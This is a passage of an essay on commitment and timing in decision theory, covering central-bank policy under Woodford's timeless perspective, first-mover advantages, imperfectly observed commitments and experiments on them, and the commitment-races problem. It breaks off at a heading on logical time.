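where κ measures how strongly output pushes up prices, Eₜπₜ₊₁ is the inflation that people in quarter t expect for the next quarter, and uₜ is a cost shock, such as a jump in retailers' markups. Expected inflation matters because most firms cannot reset their prices every quarter. A firm that expects other prices to rise soon will raise its own by more today. So a believable promise of low inflation next quarter lowers inflation this quarter, before the bank has done anything to keep the promise.

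Woodford compares three ways of making policy. Under *discretion*, the bank chooses afresh each quarter and takes expectations as given. Woodford says one could equally imagine a series of policymakers who each serve for one quarter, which is roughly how Schwarz thinks a causal decision theorist should regard her later selves. Under *commitment from date zero*, the bank works out the best complete plan in quarter 0 and sticks to it. Under the *timeless perspective*, it follows the rule it would have committed to in the distant past. For each policy, minimising the loss gives a simple condition for the bank to meet.

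| | In quarter 0 | In every later quarter |
|---|---|---|
| **Discretion** | π₀ = −(λ/κ)(x₀ − x*) | πₜ = −(λ/κ)(xₜ − x*) |
| **Commitment from date zero** | π₀ = −(λ/κ)(x₀ − x*) | πₜ = −(λ/κ)(xₜ − xₜ₋₁) |
| **Timeless perspective** | π₀ = −(λ/κ)(x₀ − x₋₁) | πₜ = −(λ/κ)(xₜ − xₜ₋₁) |

A bank that commits from date zero meets the same condition as a discretionary bank in its first quarter and the same condition as a timeless bank in every later quarter.

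### Why the first quarter is special

Suppose that λ and κ are both 0.5, each bank would like output to be 2 per cent above its natural level, and there are no shocks. To keep the figures round, let β be 1 and the output gap in the quarter before the bank starts be zero. The three banks then produce these inflation rates.

| Quarter | Discretion | Commitment from date zero | Timeless perspective |
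|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.125 | 0 |

Everybody expects the discretionary bank's 2 per cent inflation, so output stays at its natural level and the bank loses 6 every quarter. The timeless bank has the same output with no inflation and loses 2 every quarter. The bank that commits from date zero has an output gap of 1 in quarter 0, 0.5 in quarter 1 and so on, and over the whole future its losses add up to 2 less than the timeless bank's.

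Woodford explains why it stops there. Inflation that people foresee raises output in the quarter when it happens, but lowers output in the quarter before, when firms are already raising their prices in anticipation. To a first approximation the two effects cancel, so a bank that plans far ahead has no reason to create inflation, however much it would like higher output. Quarter 0 is the exception. Firms have already set their prices for quarter −1, so the bank can raise output in quarter 0 through inflation without reducing it in the quarter before.

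But the date-zero plan calls for inflation of 0.5 in quarter 1. If the bank made a new plan in that quarter, treating it as the new date zero, it would choose 1 again and reduce its remaining losses by a further 0.5. Svensson and Woodford observe that a bank which allows itself a surprise "just this once" will find one last surprise equally appealing later. If the bank starts again every quarter and people come to expect this, inflation goes to 2 and the bank loses everything it hoped to gain by committing.

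### One cost shock, three responses

Commitment also helps a bank that has no wish to push output above its natural level. Set x* to zero and keep the other numbers. Last quarter a cost shock of 3 hit the economy while a governor who used discretion was in charge, and he left behind an output gap of −2. This quarter he has retired, and a second shock, of 6, arrives and lasts for one quarter only. His successor can follow any of the three rules. Each cell gives inflation and then the output gap. (Inflation here is measured from the bank's usual target, so a negative figure need not mean falling prices.)

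| Quarter | Discretion | Commitment from date zero | Timeless perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, −4 | 3, −3 | 2, −4 |
| 1 | 0, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | −0.75, −0.75 | −1, −1 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | −0.375, −0.375 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| **Total loss, all quarters** | 24 | 18 | 20 |

Under discretion, the shock's effects end when the shock does. Firms in quarter 0 therefore expect no restraint later, so the bank has to respond to the whole shock at once.

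If the new governor commits from date zero, she promises to hold inflation below target for some time after the shock has gone. Firms therefore expect −1.5 for quarter 1, which offsets 25% of the shock while it is happening. This gives her less inflation and a shallower slump than under discretion. In quarter 1 the shock is over, and she could have inflation and output exactly where she wants them, but she has to depress both only because people were counting on it the quarter before. She is like Parfit's hitchhiker at the cash machine, although her loss is modest.

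The timeless governor treats her predecessor's slump as if it had come with a promise of this kind. If he had followed her rule, his gap of −2 would have come with a commitment to inflation 1 point below target this quarter, and she honours that commitment as well as responding to the new shock. As a result, her inflation is lower in quarter 0 and her slump is deeper than if she had committed from date zero, and her loss is 2 higher. If she had inherited a gap of zero, the two rules would have coincided.

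### Woodford's reasons for giving up the first quarter

The timeless governor accepts the burden of keeping a promise that nobody made. Woodford defends this mainly because the governor will want people to believe similar promises from her in future. A bank that exploits existing expectations today because they are fixed could use the same argument next quarter. By declining to exploit them, it acts now as it wants people to expect it to act later. Svensson and Woodford make this a condition of the rule, requiring that any constraint the bank accepts in its first quarter be one it would also choose to meet in every later quarter.

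Woodford's other main argument starts from the fact that a central bank has to be able to revise its plan, because it will not believe in the same model of the economy forever. If it drew up a fresh date-zero plan at every revision, each new plan would begin with a burst of inflation, and people would learn to expect one whenever the bank's economists announced better estimates. Estimates improve a little all the time, so the bank would always have an excuse, and its commitment would be indistinguishable from discretion. A bank that chooses a timeless rule at each revision is not tempted to use revisions as an excuse for inflation. If its model has not really changed, it arrives at the rule it already had.

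These are good reasons for treating this quarter like any other, and they don't depend on anything having happened in the distant past. The distant past is only a device for finding a rule with no special first quarter. Because the reasons concern effects, a causal decision theorist could accept them, provided that exploiting people today really would make them more suspicious tomorrow. If the public could be persuaded that the old governor's retirement was a unique occasion, the new governor would do better to exploit people this quarter and behave impeccably afterwards.

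Svensson and Woodford concede in a footnote that a timeless rule does not remove the incentive to deviate in order to reduce expected losses from the present on. They do not try to model what enables a bank to commit. They claim only that a commitment is more credible when the bank's own past reasoning does not justify breaking it.

### How much should the bank honour?

If the bank is to keep promises that it never made, it has to work out what they would have been. Dennis (2001), in *Pre-commitment, the Timeless Perspective, and Policymaking from Behind a Veil of Uncertainty*, shows that a continuum of answers meets Woodford's definition. The new governor could use the output gap that her predecessor actually left, −2, or the gap that last quarter's shock would have produced if the bank had been following the timeless rule all along, −1.5. With the second method, she would aim for inflation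 of 2.25 in quarter 0 instead of 2. Dennis lists several other methods, including some based on past inflation or on the price level. The methods agree if the economy has been on the timeless path for a long time, but generally differ otherwise.

Svensson and Woodford had already said that there are infinitely many such paths. They did not think it mattered much, because the paths differ only in a component that fades away, and respond identically to new shocks. That is true, but the timeless rule and commitment from date zero differ in the same way, so someone who thinks the first quarter is important enough to argue about can hardly dismiss the choice between methods.

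Dennis adds that a timeless rule is not necessarily better than discretion, as the example of the two governors shows. With an inherited gap of g, the total loss under the timeless rule is 18 + g²/2, whereas under discretion it is 24 regardless of the gap. If the old governor had left a gap of −4, his successor would lose 26 by following the timeless rule and would have done better to continue with discretion.

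Dennis (2008), in *When is Discretion Superior to Timeless Perspective Policymaking?*, considers a more realistic case in which κ is only 0.025. Commitment from date zero then improves on discretion by 4.3 per cent. The timeless rule does as well as that commitment if the inherited gap is zero, but worse than discretion if the gap exceeds roughly half a per cent in either direction. Dennis points out that a bank facing a gap that large might well abandon the timeless rule, so the rule has its own time-inconsistency problem.

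In case his starting point was an unlucky one, he also averages over the gaps that a bank following the timeless rule would tend to inherit, given the current shock. Discretion still does better when the Phillips curve is flat (κ is small) or when the bank cares a lot about output. With a flat curve, the bank has to move output a long way to shift inflation, and each large movement leaves it a large commitment to honour in the next quarter. He finds the same pattern in a bigger model with sticky wages and several kinds of shock, though he allows that discretion's advantage may be small. Sauer (2010) likewise concludes that the short-run losses from the timeless rule can be larger than its long-run gains.

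### Judging rules by their average

Other critics accept that the bank should have one unchanging rule and deny that Woodford has found the best one. In 2002, Jensen and McCallum, in *The Non-Optimality of Proposed Monetary Policy Rules Under Timeless-Perspective Commitment*, judged rules by the *unconditional expectation* of the loss, which is the average over all the conditions in which the economy might find itself. On that test a slightly different rule does better. With x* at zero, it is

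πₜ = −(λ/κ)(xₜ − βxₜ₋₁).

The only change is the β in front of last quarter's gap. If β is 0.99, the bank honours 99 per cent of what it inherits.

The β comes from the Phillips curve, in which a promise about next quarter's inflation lowers this quarter's inflation by only β times as much. A bank planning from date zero also discounts next quarter's losses by β, so the benefit of the promise and the loss from keeping it shrink in the same proportion, and the bank keeps the promise in full. A bank that minimises its average loss over all conditions gives every quarter the same weight. The benefit still shrinks by the factor β but the loss from keeping the promise does not, so under the best rule the bank keeps the promise slightly less than fully. *Optimal Monetary Policy Rules from a Timeless Perspective* shows formally that minimising the unconditional expectation of losses leads to these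 alternative rules.

McCallum (2005), in *What Is the Proper Perspective for Monetary Policy Optimality?*, calls commitment from date zero "strategically incoherent" because it gives the bank a reason every quarter to depart from its own plan. He describes the alternative as "fully timeless". He finds that it is always superior on the unconditional test, but not always when judged from the economy's actual starting condition.

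Woodford replied in 2010 that if a bank chooses its coefficients to minimise losses from the economy's actual condition, the best coefficients depend on the gap it has inherited. When it reconsiders a year later with a different gap, it will choose different ones. He argued that Jensen and McCallum avoid this only by evaluating rules from imaginary starting conditions. But if imaginary conditions are allowed, his own rule is best too, for a bank that imagines it inherited a gap equal to its target. He also objected that their test starts each rule from the conditions that rule tends to create, so one rule may beat another only because it starts from easier conditions. And since β is very close to 1, he doubted that the two rules would differ much in practice.

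The last point seems to me right about the size of the stakes, and the first is right about the logic. Each rule is best only from a position other than the bank's actual one, which is another case of the general problem of choosing a standpoint. Woodford's reply puts his rule on an equal footing with its rival, but it gives the bank no independent reason to imagine an inherited gap of zero.

The choice of test also explains why studies can seem to contradict each other about discretion. McCallum and Nelson (2004), in *Timeless Perspectives vs. Discretionary Monetary Policy In Forward-Looking Models*, used the unconditional average and found the timeless rule at least as good as discretion in every case they examined. Dennis objects that this average ignores the transition to the new rule. In the long run, the timeless rule and commitment from date zero lead to the same behaviour, so a comparison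 of long-run averages compares discretion with the best possible commitment and leaves out the quarters in which the timeless bank does worse because it acts as if it had committed long ago.

### What central banks have done

According to Dennis, Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, has used the timeless perspective to construct its published interest rate forecasts. But Clerc and Boianovsky (2026), in *Michael Woodford's Interest & Prices after 20 years*, report that no major central bank has explicitly committed to the kind of rule Woodford recommends. Economists mostly use such rules as a benchmark for judging other policies. Clerc and Boianovsky suggest that central bankers want room for judgement, and that they may not think the gains worth the trouble. On McCallum and Nelson's figures, commitment reduces losses by 20 per cent on average compared with discretion, but by only about 2 per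 cent for some parameter values. The gains also shrink if people form their expectations by looking backwards, and in models where people do this, some strongly history-dependent rules make the economy unstable.

In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed solving part of the problem by appointing a governor who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the first example above, a discretionary governor who gave output half the usual weight would produce inflation of 1 instead of 2. She would need no commitment, because she would be following her own preferences. Clerc and Boianovsky cite a finding that such a governor also responds better to cost shocks, but that cannot be true of every shock. Faced with the one-quarter shock of 6, she would choose inflation of 3 and an output gap of −6, for a loss of 27 by the public's standards, compared with 24 under an ordinary discretionary governor.

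Central banks have come closest to following Woodford's advice when interest rates were stuck at zero. He describes a simulation from his work with Gauti Eggertsson in which a crisis lasts 15 quarters. A discretionary bank raises rates as soon as the crisis ends, and people who foresee this spend less while it lasts. The best commitment keeps rates at zero for about another year, producing a brief boom that the bank will not want when it arrives. Because people expect the boom, the slump is much milder. Clerc and Boianovsky note that this reasoning underlies the "forward guidance" that many central banks gave after the crisis of 2008 and again during the pandemic. They add that one of them is still working on whether the timeless perspective makes a rule time-consistent in Kydland and Prescott's own sense.

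### The public as a predictor

The bank's position looks much like Newcomb's problem, since firms act on their forecasts of the bank's choice before it chooses. Svensson and Woodford even assume that the public understands the bank's decision procedure perfectly, including its model of the economy, much as a predictor might read an agent's code. Commitment from date zero corresponds to Son-of-CDT, which makes an exception for forecasts made before the commitment, while the timeless bank makes no such exception.

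But firms base their expectations on the governor's record, the bank's announcements and last year's prices, not on a copy of the bank's reasoning. If firms had somehow foreseen the new governor's timeless rule last quarter, they would have expected inflation of −1 this quarter, since nobody could foresee the second shock. With the same output gap, last quarter's inflation would then have been 1 instead of 2. They actually expected zero, because the old governor was in office and they knew his habits. The new governor's restraint now cannot undo that extra point of inflation. A one-boxer finds the million because of her own disposition, but the new governor inherits expectations based on her predecessor's.

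Functional decision theory does not give her a reason to honour last quarter's expectations either, because they came from a different calculation, about a different governor. The theory would begin to favour honouring them only if firms had good reason to anticipate her rule before she took office.

A central banker has an advantage over the agent in Newcomb's problem, because the public will form new expectations next quarter and the quarter after that. A causal decision theorist who takes both boxes from a predictor she will never meet again can still advise a central bank to behave well today, as long as people are watching. The case for the timeless rule therefore rests much more on future expectations than on those already formed.

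It also requires the public to know about the rule. A predictor who scans an agent's code will detect a resolution that the agent has told nobody about. Firms cannot detect a central bank's resolution this way, and Woodford, in a 2004 passage quoted by Clerc and Boianovsky, writes that there is "no point to a secret commitment" if people go on expecting the bank to look only forwards. A governor who privately adopted Woodford's rule would face the drawbacks of following it from the first quarter and would gain nothing until people noticed.

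## Moving first and being seen to move first

A central bank gains nothing from a commitment that nobody knows about. Schelling reached a similar conclusion about commitments in general in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, summarise him as saying that a commitment gives one side an advantage only if it is irreversible and the other side reliably learns of it. Neither condition is about timing, although a commitment generally has to be made before the other side can learn of it. The example of a small market helps to separate the advantage of moving early from the advantage of being seen to have moved.

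### Two springs

Two springs with different owners supply a town with mineral water. Bottling costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus the total number of units the owners bring to market. An owner who expects her rival to bring q units does best to bring (12 − q)/2. If both choose at the same time, each brings 4 units, since this is the only pair of outputs that are best replies to each other. The price is then 4 and each owner earns 16.

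Now suppose one owner delivers her water first and the other watches. The follower will bring half of what the leader leaves, so a leader who brings q units earns q × (12 − q)/2, which is greatest when q is 6.

| | First owner's output | Second owner's output | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They choose together | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16, 16 |
| The second sees the first's output | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18, 9 |

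Economists call the first result the Cournot outcome and the second the Stackelberg outcome. Both of Schelling's conditions matter to the leader. Once the follower has brought 3 units, the leader would rather have brought 4.5, which would earn her 20.25. If she could quietly take some water home, the follower would expect her to and would not settle for 3. If the follower cannot see her output and brings 4 units as usual, she earns only 12 by bringing 6.

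A follower who doesn't see the leader's quantity is in the same position as one who chooses at the same time. She can pick a quantity, but she can't make it depend on the leader's. Each owner therefore has the same strategies, with the same payoffs, as when they choose together. Game theorists say the two games have the same *strategic form*. Von Neumann and Morgenstern concluded that the order of unobserved moves never matters.

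An observed first move isn't always an advantage, either. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who shows her hand early loses every time. She can protect herself if she can commit to a randomised strategy, for instance by publicly binding herself to follow the roll of a die. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that a leader who can do this gets at least as much as she would in the simultaneous game.

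### Leading from behind

The Baron acts last, yet he is the leader in the blackmail game, because the Countess chooses her answer as a reply to his tactic. *The Blackmail Equation* first lists what he needs in ordinary terms. He has to act after her, both so that she cannot react to his act and so that he can react to hers. He also has to be able to commit to a tactic, and she has to find the commitment plausible. Armstrong then restates these needs for two programs, with no clock:

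1. The two parties exchange source code.
2. Both are rational.
3. The Countess can only pay or refuse.
4. The Baron can choose among tactics that depend on what she does.
5. He models her as treating his decision as a fixed fact that she cannot influence.
6. She really does treat it that way.

A party in the Baron's position has what Yudkowsky called a *superior epistemic vantage*. Armstrong points out that the predictor in Newcomb's problem has it too. The predictor follows a rule that depends on the agent's choice, while the agent has no strategy of the form "if he follows that rule, I will take both boxes".

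Two parties cannot hold this vantage over each other. The Baron holds it only if the Countess takes his tactic as given and replies to it. If she also held it over him, he would have to take her strategy as given and reply to that. If each chooses a strategy expecting the other to respond to it, at least one of them is wrong. The owners of the springs can make the same mistake. If each brings 6 units because she expects the other to bring only 3, the total is 12, the price is zero and neither earns anything.

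A third party can still hold the vantage over the Baron. In Armstrong's example, the Countess's brother, the Archduke, threatens to shoot the Baron if he adopts the blackmail or blabbermouth tactic. The Baron then replies to the Archduke, and the Countess replies to the Baron.

Armstrong admits in a footnote that he has simplified the argument. The Countess may speculate about what else the Baron might do, and may even have a dozen other options, as long as both know that the speculation won't affect her choice and that she can't use the options. But the argument then depends mostly on the sixth condition. Armstrong assumes that the Countess adapts to the Baron, but he doesn't explain why the Baron doesn't adapt to her.

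Timing could be the explanation if the Baron's letter arrived before the Countess had thought about blackmail. FAWS interprets the slogan "whoever precommits first wins" to mean that the winner is whoever makes the other side learn of its commitment in time. If the Baron already knew that the Countess would not back down, she would have the lead even if she had never made a resolution.

A rule can also determine who moves first. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) studies an informed adviser and a customer who must decide what to do. For example, a technician might know whether an appliance is worth repairing but earn more by selling a new one. Before the technician learns anything about the appliance, the two can make public, binding promises of payment, such as a guarantee from the technician or a tip from the customer for a successful repair.

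| Who promises first | Lowest total welfare in equilibrium | Is the highest possible total welfare always attainable? |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser | As high as the best single decision made without advice | No |
| The customer | Can be lower than without any promises | Yes |
| Both together | Can be lower than in every equilibrium without promises | No |

In all three cases, both parties know all the promises before the technician gives any advice. The cases differ only in whether one party can adapt its promise to the other's, and that is enough to change what the parties can achieve.

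### A slightly unreliable report

Models of commitment usually assume that one party moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly. Bagwell (1995) separated these assumptions in *Commitment and observability in games* by making the follower's information slightly unreliable. Huck and Müller used a similar game, with payoffs in German marks. The leader chooses a high or normal output, and the follower a low or normal one. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first.

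| | Follower: low | Follower: normal |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: high** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader: normal** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the leader and follower choose at the same time, both choose normal output, because the leader earns more from normal output whatever the follower does. If the follower sees the leader's output first, the leader chooses high output, the follower responds with low output, and the leader earns 4.80 instead of 3.20.

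Now suppose that the follower receives a report of the leader's output, and the report is wrong one time in 100. There is no equilibrium in which the leader is certain to choose high. If there were, the follower would choose low whatever the report, because she would treat a report of "normal" as a mistake. The leader would then do better to choose normal and earn 6.40. In the only equilibrium without randomising, both choose normal and the follower ignores the report. The argument also holds if the report is wrong one time in a million. Bagwell concluded that even slight noise eliminates the first mover's advantage.

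*The Fragility of Commitment* finds that the leader also loses the advantage of moving first when the follower sees perfectly but has to pay a small fee to look. The follower has no reason to pay to see a move she can already predict, and moving first doesn't help the leader if the follower doesn't look. The paper finds that the advantage returns if players are less than fully rational.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding randomised strategies. Let ε be the probability that the report is wrong. In one equilibrium of Huck and Müller's game, the leader chooses normal with probability ε and high otherwise. A report of "normal" is then just as likely to be true as false, which leaves the follower indifferent between her two replies. She chooses low after every report of "high", and after a report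 of "normal" she chooses low with probability

(1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε).

When ε is 1 per cent, this probability is about 49 per cent and the leader earns 4.78 on average, almost as much as with perfect observation. When ε is 10 per cent, she still earns 4.60. Other theorists found that this result is fairly general. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that, apart from games with special coincidences among the payoffs, some equilibrium with slight noise always comes close to an outcome possible with perfect observation. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment when the follower can pay for a more precise report.

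The follower only needs some doubt about what the leader did to have a reason to use the report. This doubt doesn't require leaders to randomise at exactly the reports' error rate, which is hard to believe of real leaders. Suppose that leaders who intend a high output accidentally produce a normal one 2 per cent of the time, while reports are wrong 1 per cent of the time. A report of "normal" is then true about two times in three, so the follower should act on it, and the leader has good reason to aim for high output. In Bagwell's equilibrium, the follower ignores the report, however accurate it is, because she is already certain of what the leader did.

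The predictor in Newcomb's problem makes mistakes, but the story stipulates that he acts on his forecast, whereas an actual blackmailer may not act on his. If the Baron is sure that every countess pays, he may dismiss an accurate report of this Countess's resolution not to pay as a rumour and write to her anyway. Her commitment would then have failed to deter him, even though she made it first and he heard about it.

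### What people do with unreliable reports

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's claim at Humboldt University in early 1998. They assigned 40 economics students to each of three versions of the game, half of them as leaders. Each student played five rounds, against a different opponent each time. In the versions with noise, the leader put a note of her choice in an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the wrong one on the outside. The follower wrote down her reply before opening the envelope. Another 22 students played ten rounds of the noisier version.

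| Chance of a wrong report | Leaders choosing high, first round | Leaders choosing high, last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1 per cent | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10 per cent, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10 per cent, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Inexperienced leaders facing 10 per cent noise behaved roughly as Bagwell predicted, but they soon changed their behaviour. Followers mostly trusted the report. In the three sessions with noise, they received a report of "high" 212 times and replied with a normal output only 16 times, so leaders learned that a high output was usually profitable.

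Oddly, leaders used their advantage less reliably when the follower saw everything. Huck and Müller attribute this to boredom, since the students understood the game by the second round and some seemed to vary their choices for the sake of it. They had too few reports of "normal" to check whether followers randomised as van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium requires. The leaders' behaviour fits that equilibrium, but it also fits the simpler explanation that followers believe what they read. Either way, noise did not destroy the advantage of experienced leaders in this game, though the result might differ if leaders could choose from more than two outputs.

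### When people know only the order

In other experiments, the second player knew that the first had already moved, but not what the move was. *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1993) used a game in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. If they match, the player who prefers that choice gets 600 points and the other gets 200. Otherwise, both get nothing.

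When the two players choose simultaneously, the only equilibrium that treats them alike has each pick her own favourite three-quarters of the time. They then match only three-eighths of the time and average 150 points each. Both would do better under a convention that gives the first mover her favourite, since even the second mover would receive 200. *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (Capra, Holt and Lin, 2025) reports that simultaneous play in the 1993 experiment converged to the randomised equilibrium, while players who knew that one of them had moved first coordinated on the first mover's favourite. It also reports similar effects from Amnon Rapoport's 1997 experiments on public goods that a group receives only if its contributions reach a threshold.

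So order alone changed behaviour. This is consistent with the argument from the strategic form, which shows only that hidden order leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. When there are several equilibria, players still need a way to settle on one. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues were mainly investigating what happens when one player can take a sure payment instead of playing, and they suggested that offering this to only one player creates a *focal point*, Schelling's term for an outcome people expect each other to choose because it stands out. Moving first could also make an outcome stand out, but so could an unrelated difference that both players had noticed, such as height. Hammond (2007), in *Beyond Normal Form Invariance*, turns the idea into a refinement of equilibrium in which the players tacitly act as they would have if the first mover had been able to announce her move.

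Colin Camerer proposed a different explanation, *virtual observability*: knowing that somebody has already moved feels much like having seen the move. To separate this from the idea that order merely favours the first mover's preferred outcome, Weber, Camerer and Knez (2004), in *Timing and Virtual Observability in Ultimatum Bargaining and “Weak Link” Coordination Games*, used a game in which everybody prefers the same equilibrium. Three players each choose an effort from 1 to 7, and each earns

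0.6 + 0.2 × (the group's lowest effort) − 0.1 × (her own effort).

In the effort game, each player earns 1.3 if all three choose 7 and 0.7 if all choose 1. A player who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 gets only 0.1. Weber and colleagues found that the order of unseen moves affected behaviour both in this game and in bargaining over how to divide a sum of money, "but not substantially". Average effort in the effort game was about one level higher when the players moved in order.

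Li (2007), in *Are there timing effects in coordination game experiments?*, attributes even this difference to the experiment's design. The groups stayed together from round to round, the same person always went first, and everyone saw the results after each round. A first mover could therefore choose 7 in the first round, at some risk, to show what she would probably do in the next. Li repeated the experiment in Shanghai with fixed groups and again found a difference of about one level. When he reshuffled the groups each round, average effort under hidden order started at 3.3 and fell to about 1.2.

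That session had only nine students, and Li does not report a simultaneous version with reshuffled groups for comparison. He did run both versions of a simpler two-player game, with 42 students in all. They made the cooperative choice 21 per cent of the time when they moved in order and 23 per cent when they moved simultaneously. But the rate ranged from 8 to 41 per cent between sessions, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Li also mentions a fixed-group session in which players chose simultaneously but were labelled first, second and last, and effort rose by as much as in the original experiment. If labels alone can raise effort this much, the actual order of moves may contribute very little.

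Capra and colleagues looked for an effect of hidden order in games with only one equilibrium, where players don't need a focal point to choose between equilibria. They had 108 participants at the Claremont Colleges play each game once in each version, with no feedback in between. In the *Traveler's Dilemma*, two travellers claim compensation for identical damaged antiques, each choosing an amount from 4 to 8 in steps of 0.5. Both receive the lower claim, but if the claims differ, the lower claimant gets 1 more and the higher claimant gets 1 less. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 4.

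A first traveller who felt that the second could see her claim would expect to be undercut by 0.5 whatever she claimed, so she would claim 8 and receive 6.5. Instead, first movers claimed less than the others. They averaged 5.57, compared with 6.14 for second movers and 5.94 when both chose simultaneously, and 37 per cent of them claimed 4, compared with 15 per cent of second movers. Capra and colleagues suggest that going first makes people examine the game more carefully, which is possible, but they thought of this explanation after seeing the data. Their comparison of first movers' claims with the same people's claims in the simultaneous game is also weaker than it looks. The difference is significant on a one-tailed test for lower claims, but virtual observability predicted higher ones, and a two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.08.

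In the other game, one player decided how much to invest with a partner, who decided how much to return. The hidden order of moves made no difference. Investors put in 1.94 units on average when they went first and 1.98 when they went second. Weber and colleagues had suspected that concerns about fairness outweigh the effect of order in bargaining, and the same could be true in this game.

A first mover might also reason that her partner will guess what she chose, so cooperating will make her partner more likely to cooperate. Between strangers in a laboratory this is usually a mistake, because the partner's guess depends on what people in general do, not on what she chose. Someone who believes that similar people decide alike may have a better reason to cooperate, as functional decision theorists hold. But she has that reason whether she moves first, second or at the same time as her partner,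 so it cannot explain an effect of order.

### When the strategy is a date

In some games, each side chooses *when* to act. In Jennifer Reinganum's 1981 model, competing firms decide at the outset when to adopt a new technology. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole modeled the same problem in 1985 but let firms respond to what their rivals had done. A simplified example shows why this changes the outcome.

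Two firms can each install a new machine in a market that will last 12 years. A firm earns 6 a year while only it has the machine, and 2 a year once both do. With n years left, the machine costs n²/2, so its price falls from 50 in year 2 to 18 in year 6 and 2 in year 10.

Suppose both firms must fix their dates at the start. If one will install in year 10, the other does best to install in year 6. It then has four years alone and two years of sharing the market, and gains 24 + 4 − 18 = 10. The later firm gains 4 − 2 = 2. Neither can do better by changing only its own date, so this is an equilibrium. There is a second equilibrium with the roles reversed, and the model doesn't determine which firm installs early.

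If firms can respond, the later firm will not accept this. By installing just before year 6, it gains nearly 10 instead of 2, because its rival then does best to wait until year 10. The rival can reason the same way, so the first installation moves earlier until being first is worth no more than being second. This happens in year 2, when the first firm gains 48 + 4 − 50 = 2.

| | First installation | Second installation | Gains |
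|---|---|---|---|
| Firms fix their dates at the outset | Year 6 | Year 10 | 10, 2 |
| Firms can respond to each other | Year 2 | Year 10 | 2, 2 |

The fixed date protects the early firm much as the Baron's commitment protects his threat. If the rival installs just before year 6, the firm will still install in year 6 and lose 6, although it could have gained 2 by waiting until year 10. The rival would also lose about 6, so it doesn't install then. The rival doesn't have to see the firm's date to be deterred, as long as it expects that date and knows the firm cannot change it.

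Stańczak and Struski (2026), in *A Reverse War of Attrition*, defend the study of fixed dates against the objection that a firm ought to reconsider once its rival has moved. They reply that the objection applies to a different game, in which firms can revise their plans. In their example, two shops still hold stock bought before the wholesale price rose. Each profits by delaying its price increase, but the last to raise its price risks running out of stock. The shops choose their dates in private and cannot change them. A shop due to go first can wait slightly longer and still be first, while two shops with the same date each want to go slightly earlier, so no pair of definite dates is an equilibrium and the shops have to randomise.

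Stańczak and Struski also allow a shop to change its date for a fee. If the fee exceeds anything the shop could gain by changing the date, the equilibrium with fixed dates survives. In the example of the machines, a firm whose rival has installed just before year 6 would gain 8 by postponing its own installation to year 10. A cancellation fee of more than 8 would therefore keep the firm to its date and deter the rival. With a smaller fee, the firm would postpone and the rival could profitably install first, even if the firm had booked its installation years before the rival thought of entering the market.

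## Races to commit before the other side

A firm that books an early installation date for a machine can deter its rival, because the rival adapts to what it expects the firm to do. If both firms adapt this way, each has a reason to fix its date before the other does, perhaps before working out what the machine is worth. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo calls this kind of contest a *commitment race* in *The Commitment Races problem*. He worries that the contestants will bind themselves too soon, with disastrous results for everyone.

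Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents he calls "consequentialists", in a narrower sense than moral philosophers use. Such an agent looks only at the expected consequences of the acts open to it and ignores how it came to have those options. He describes these agents as cowards because they give in to credible threats when resisting would be worse for them, unless they have a reputation to protect, and as bullies because they make threats when they expect others to give in.

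### Throwing out the steering wheel

In this version of Chicken, the drivers are Alice and Bob. A driver who keeps going while the other swerves gains 1, and the one who swerves loses 1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if they crash, each loses 10. A driver who throws out her steering wheel can no longer swerve. If the other driver sees this and is a consequentialist, he swerves.

Before the game begins, each driver can either throw out the steering wheel immediately or look first at what the other has done. In this example, a driver who looks and sees that the other's wheel is missing will swerve. If both drivers look, they find both wheels in place and both swerve. Each cell gives Alice's payoff first.

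| | Bob looks first | Bob throws at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice looks first** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Alice throws at once** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

These are the payoffs of Chicken again, so throwing out the steering wheel only moves the drivers' problem earlier. Let q be the probability that the other driver looks first. Throwing at once has an expected payoff of q − 10(1 − q) and looking first has one of −(1 − q), so throwing is better if q is above 0.9. A driver who is 95 per cent sure that her opponent will look first therefore has a reason to throw at once, but if both drivers reason this way, they crash.

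Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who could see the crash coming might not make a wiser commitment, because finding one takes thought, and an agent who stops to think may learn of the other side's commitment and give in to it. Both sides would gain if both learned more before committing, but each gains by committing while the other is still learning. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who was lucky that she could not bind herself to do it.

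Similarly, he resolved to follow updateless choice when he first heard of it, and he is now glad that he had no way to make the resolution binding. He thinks becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once, all based on what one happens to believe that day. He thinks the problem matters because an AI system that could rewrite its own code might be able to make such a resolution binding.

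### Logical time

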